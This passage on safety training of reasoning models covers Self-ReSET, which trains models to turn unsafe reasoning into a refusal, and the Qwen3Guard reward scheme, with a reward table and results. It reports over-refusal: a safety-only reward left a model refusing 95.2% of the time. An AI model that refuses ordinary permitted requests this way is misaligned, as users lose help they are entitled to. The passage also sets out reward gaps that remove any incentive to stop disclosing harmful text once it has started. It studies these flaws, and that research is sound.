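Developers can also train the model itself to recover from a bad start. *Self-ReSET* (2026) trains reasoning models to notice when their reasoning has become unsafe and end with a refusal. In one of its examples, the trained model recovers this way, while in another it declines directly without any unsafe reasoning. Two examples can't show how often either happens, but the second illustrates that training a model to recover need not make it start badly.

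The reward has to make turning back worthwhile. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a reward for safety training that judges the private reasoning as well as the answer. A separate model scores helpfulness, and the reward is that score unless the response is unsafe or a refusal. If either the reasoning or the answer is unsafe, the reward is at most −10. A refusal without unsafe reasoning gets at most −5. When the helpfulness score is above −5, the results are:

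| Private reasoning | Answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Refusal | −5 |
| Unsafe | Refusal | −10 |
| Unsafe | Harmful | −10 |

Once its reasoning is unsafe, the model earns no extra reward by refusing, even though refusing prevents all harm to the user. The reward still trains the model to avoid unsafe reasoning, and it worked well overall. With reasoning turned on, a 4-billion-parameter model's share of safe responses rose from 59.0% to 97.4% according to one judge and from 43.8% to 83.4% according to another, while its refusal rate stayed near 6%. A simpler reward for safety alone made the model's responses almost perfectly safe, but it refused 95.2% of the time. Neither result shows whether the model became better or worse at recovering once it had started to reason unsafely.

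Penalizing displayed text by its worst prefix has the same weakness. After the second sentence of response B, the penalty is already 0.9, so continuing to the end of the procedure adds at most 0.1. If the penalty grew with each new piece of harmful information, stopping at any point would score better than disclosing more. For text that a user can read, an immediate refusal should score highest, a refusal after partial disclosure lower, and a complete harmful answer lowest. For reasoning that stays private, early and late refusals can score the same.
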